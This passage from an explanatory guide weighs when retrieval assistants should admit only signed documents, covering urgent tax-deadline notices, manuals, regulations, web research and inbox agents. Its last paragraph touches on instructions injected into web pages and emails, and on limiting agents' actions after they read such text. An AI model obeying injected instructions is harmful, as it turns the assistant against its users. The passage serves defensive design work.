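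Urgent documents need a separate procedure. Suppose a storm hits on a Friday, and the tax agency extends a filing deadline on its website but publishes the signed notice on Monday. Over the weekend, a strict gate blocks the announcement as it would a forgery, just as the manifest of approved files blocked the genuine fire-safety amendment. The assistant may then find the old signed notice and tell people the wrong deadline instead of refusing to answer.

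Staff should be able to admit such an announcement, but attackers can fake urgency. The officer on duty could call the agency on a number already on file, sign the exact text instead of approving the website, and set the exception to expire on Monday. If the office makes these exceptions every week, it should press the agency to sign its announcements.

### Where a strict gate is practical

| Use | Who writes the text | What a strict gate would exclude |
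|---|---|---|
| Equipment manuals | A few manufacturers | Little, once they or the operator sign the manuals |
| Regulations and official notices | A few agencies | Unsigned guidance and urgent announcements |
| Internal policies | The operator's own staff | Almost nothing, if the operator signs them |
| Public software packages | Many thousands of maintainers | Many ordinary installations |
| Open web research | Anyone | Nearly everything |
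| Inbox assistant | Anyone who knows the address | Most mail from outside |

The case for gating is strongest for the collections in the first three rows. They have few publishers and change slowly, so one review can support thousands of answers. An aircraft maintenance assistant, for example, should never need bolt-tightening instructions from an unknown source. The operator can check each manual once and sign it with its own key, so it doesn't have to wait for publishers to adopt signing.

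Outsiders have few ways into a well-run collection anyway. If only three employees can add manuals, ordinary access controls already keep strangers out, and a signature gate would not stop an employee who signs a bad manual. But many collections grow by automatic copying from shared drives and websites, and their operators may not know everything in them. A gate at retrieval would also catch changes to stored files. Since it takes few resources to run once someone has signed the documents, even this modest benefit may justify it.

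The case for signature gating is weakest for agents that research the open web or manage an inbox, because their job is to read what strangers write. These agents can still require signatures on their tools, skills and standing instructions, which come from a few publishers. To defend against instructions injected into web pages and emails, they need limits on what they can do after reading them.
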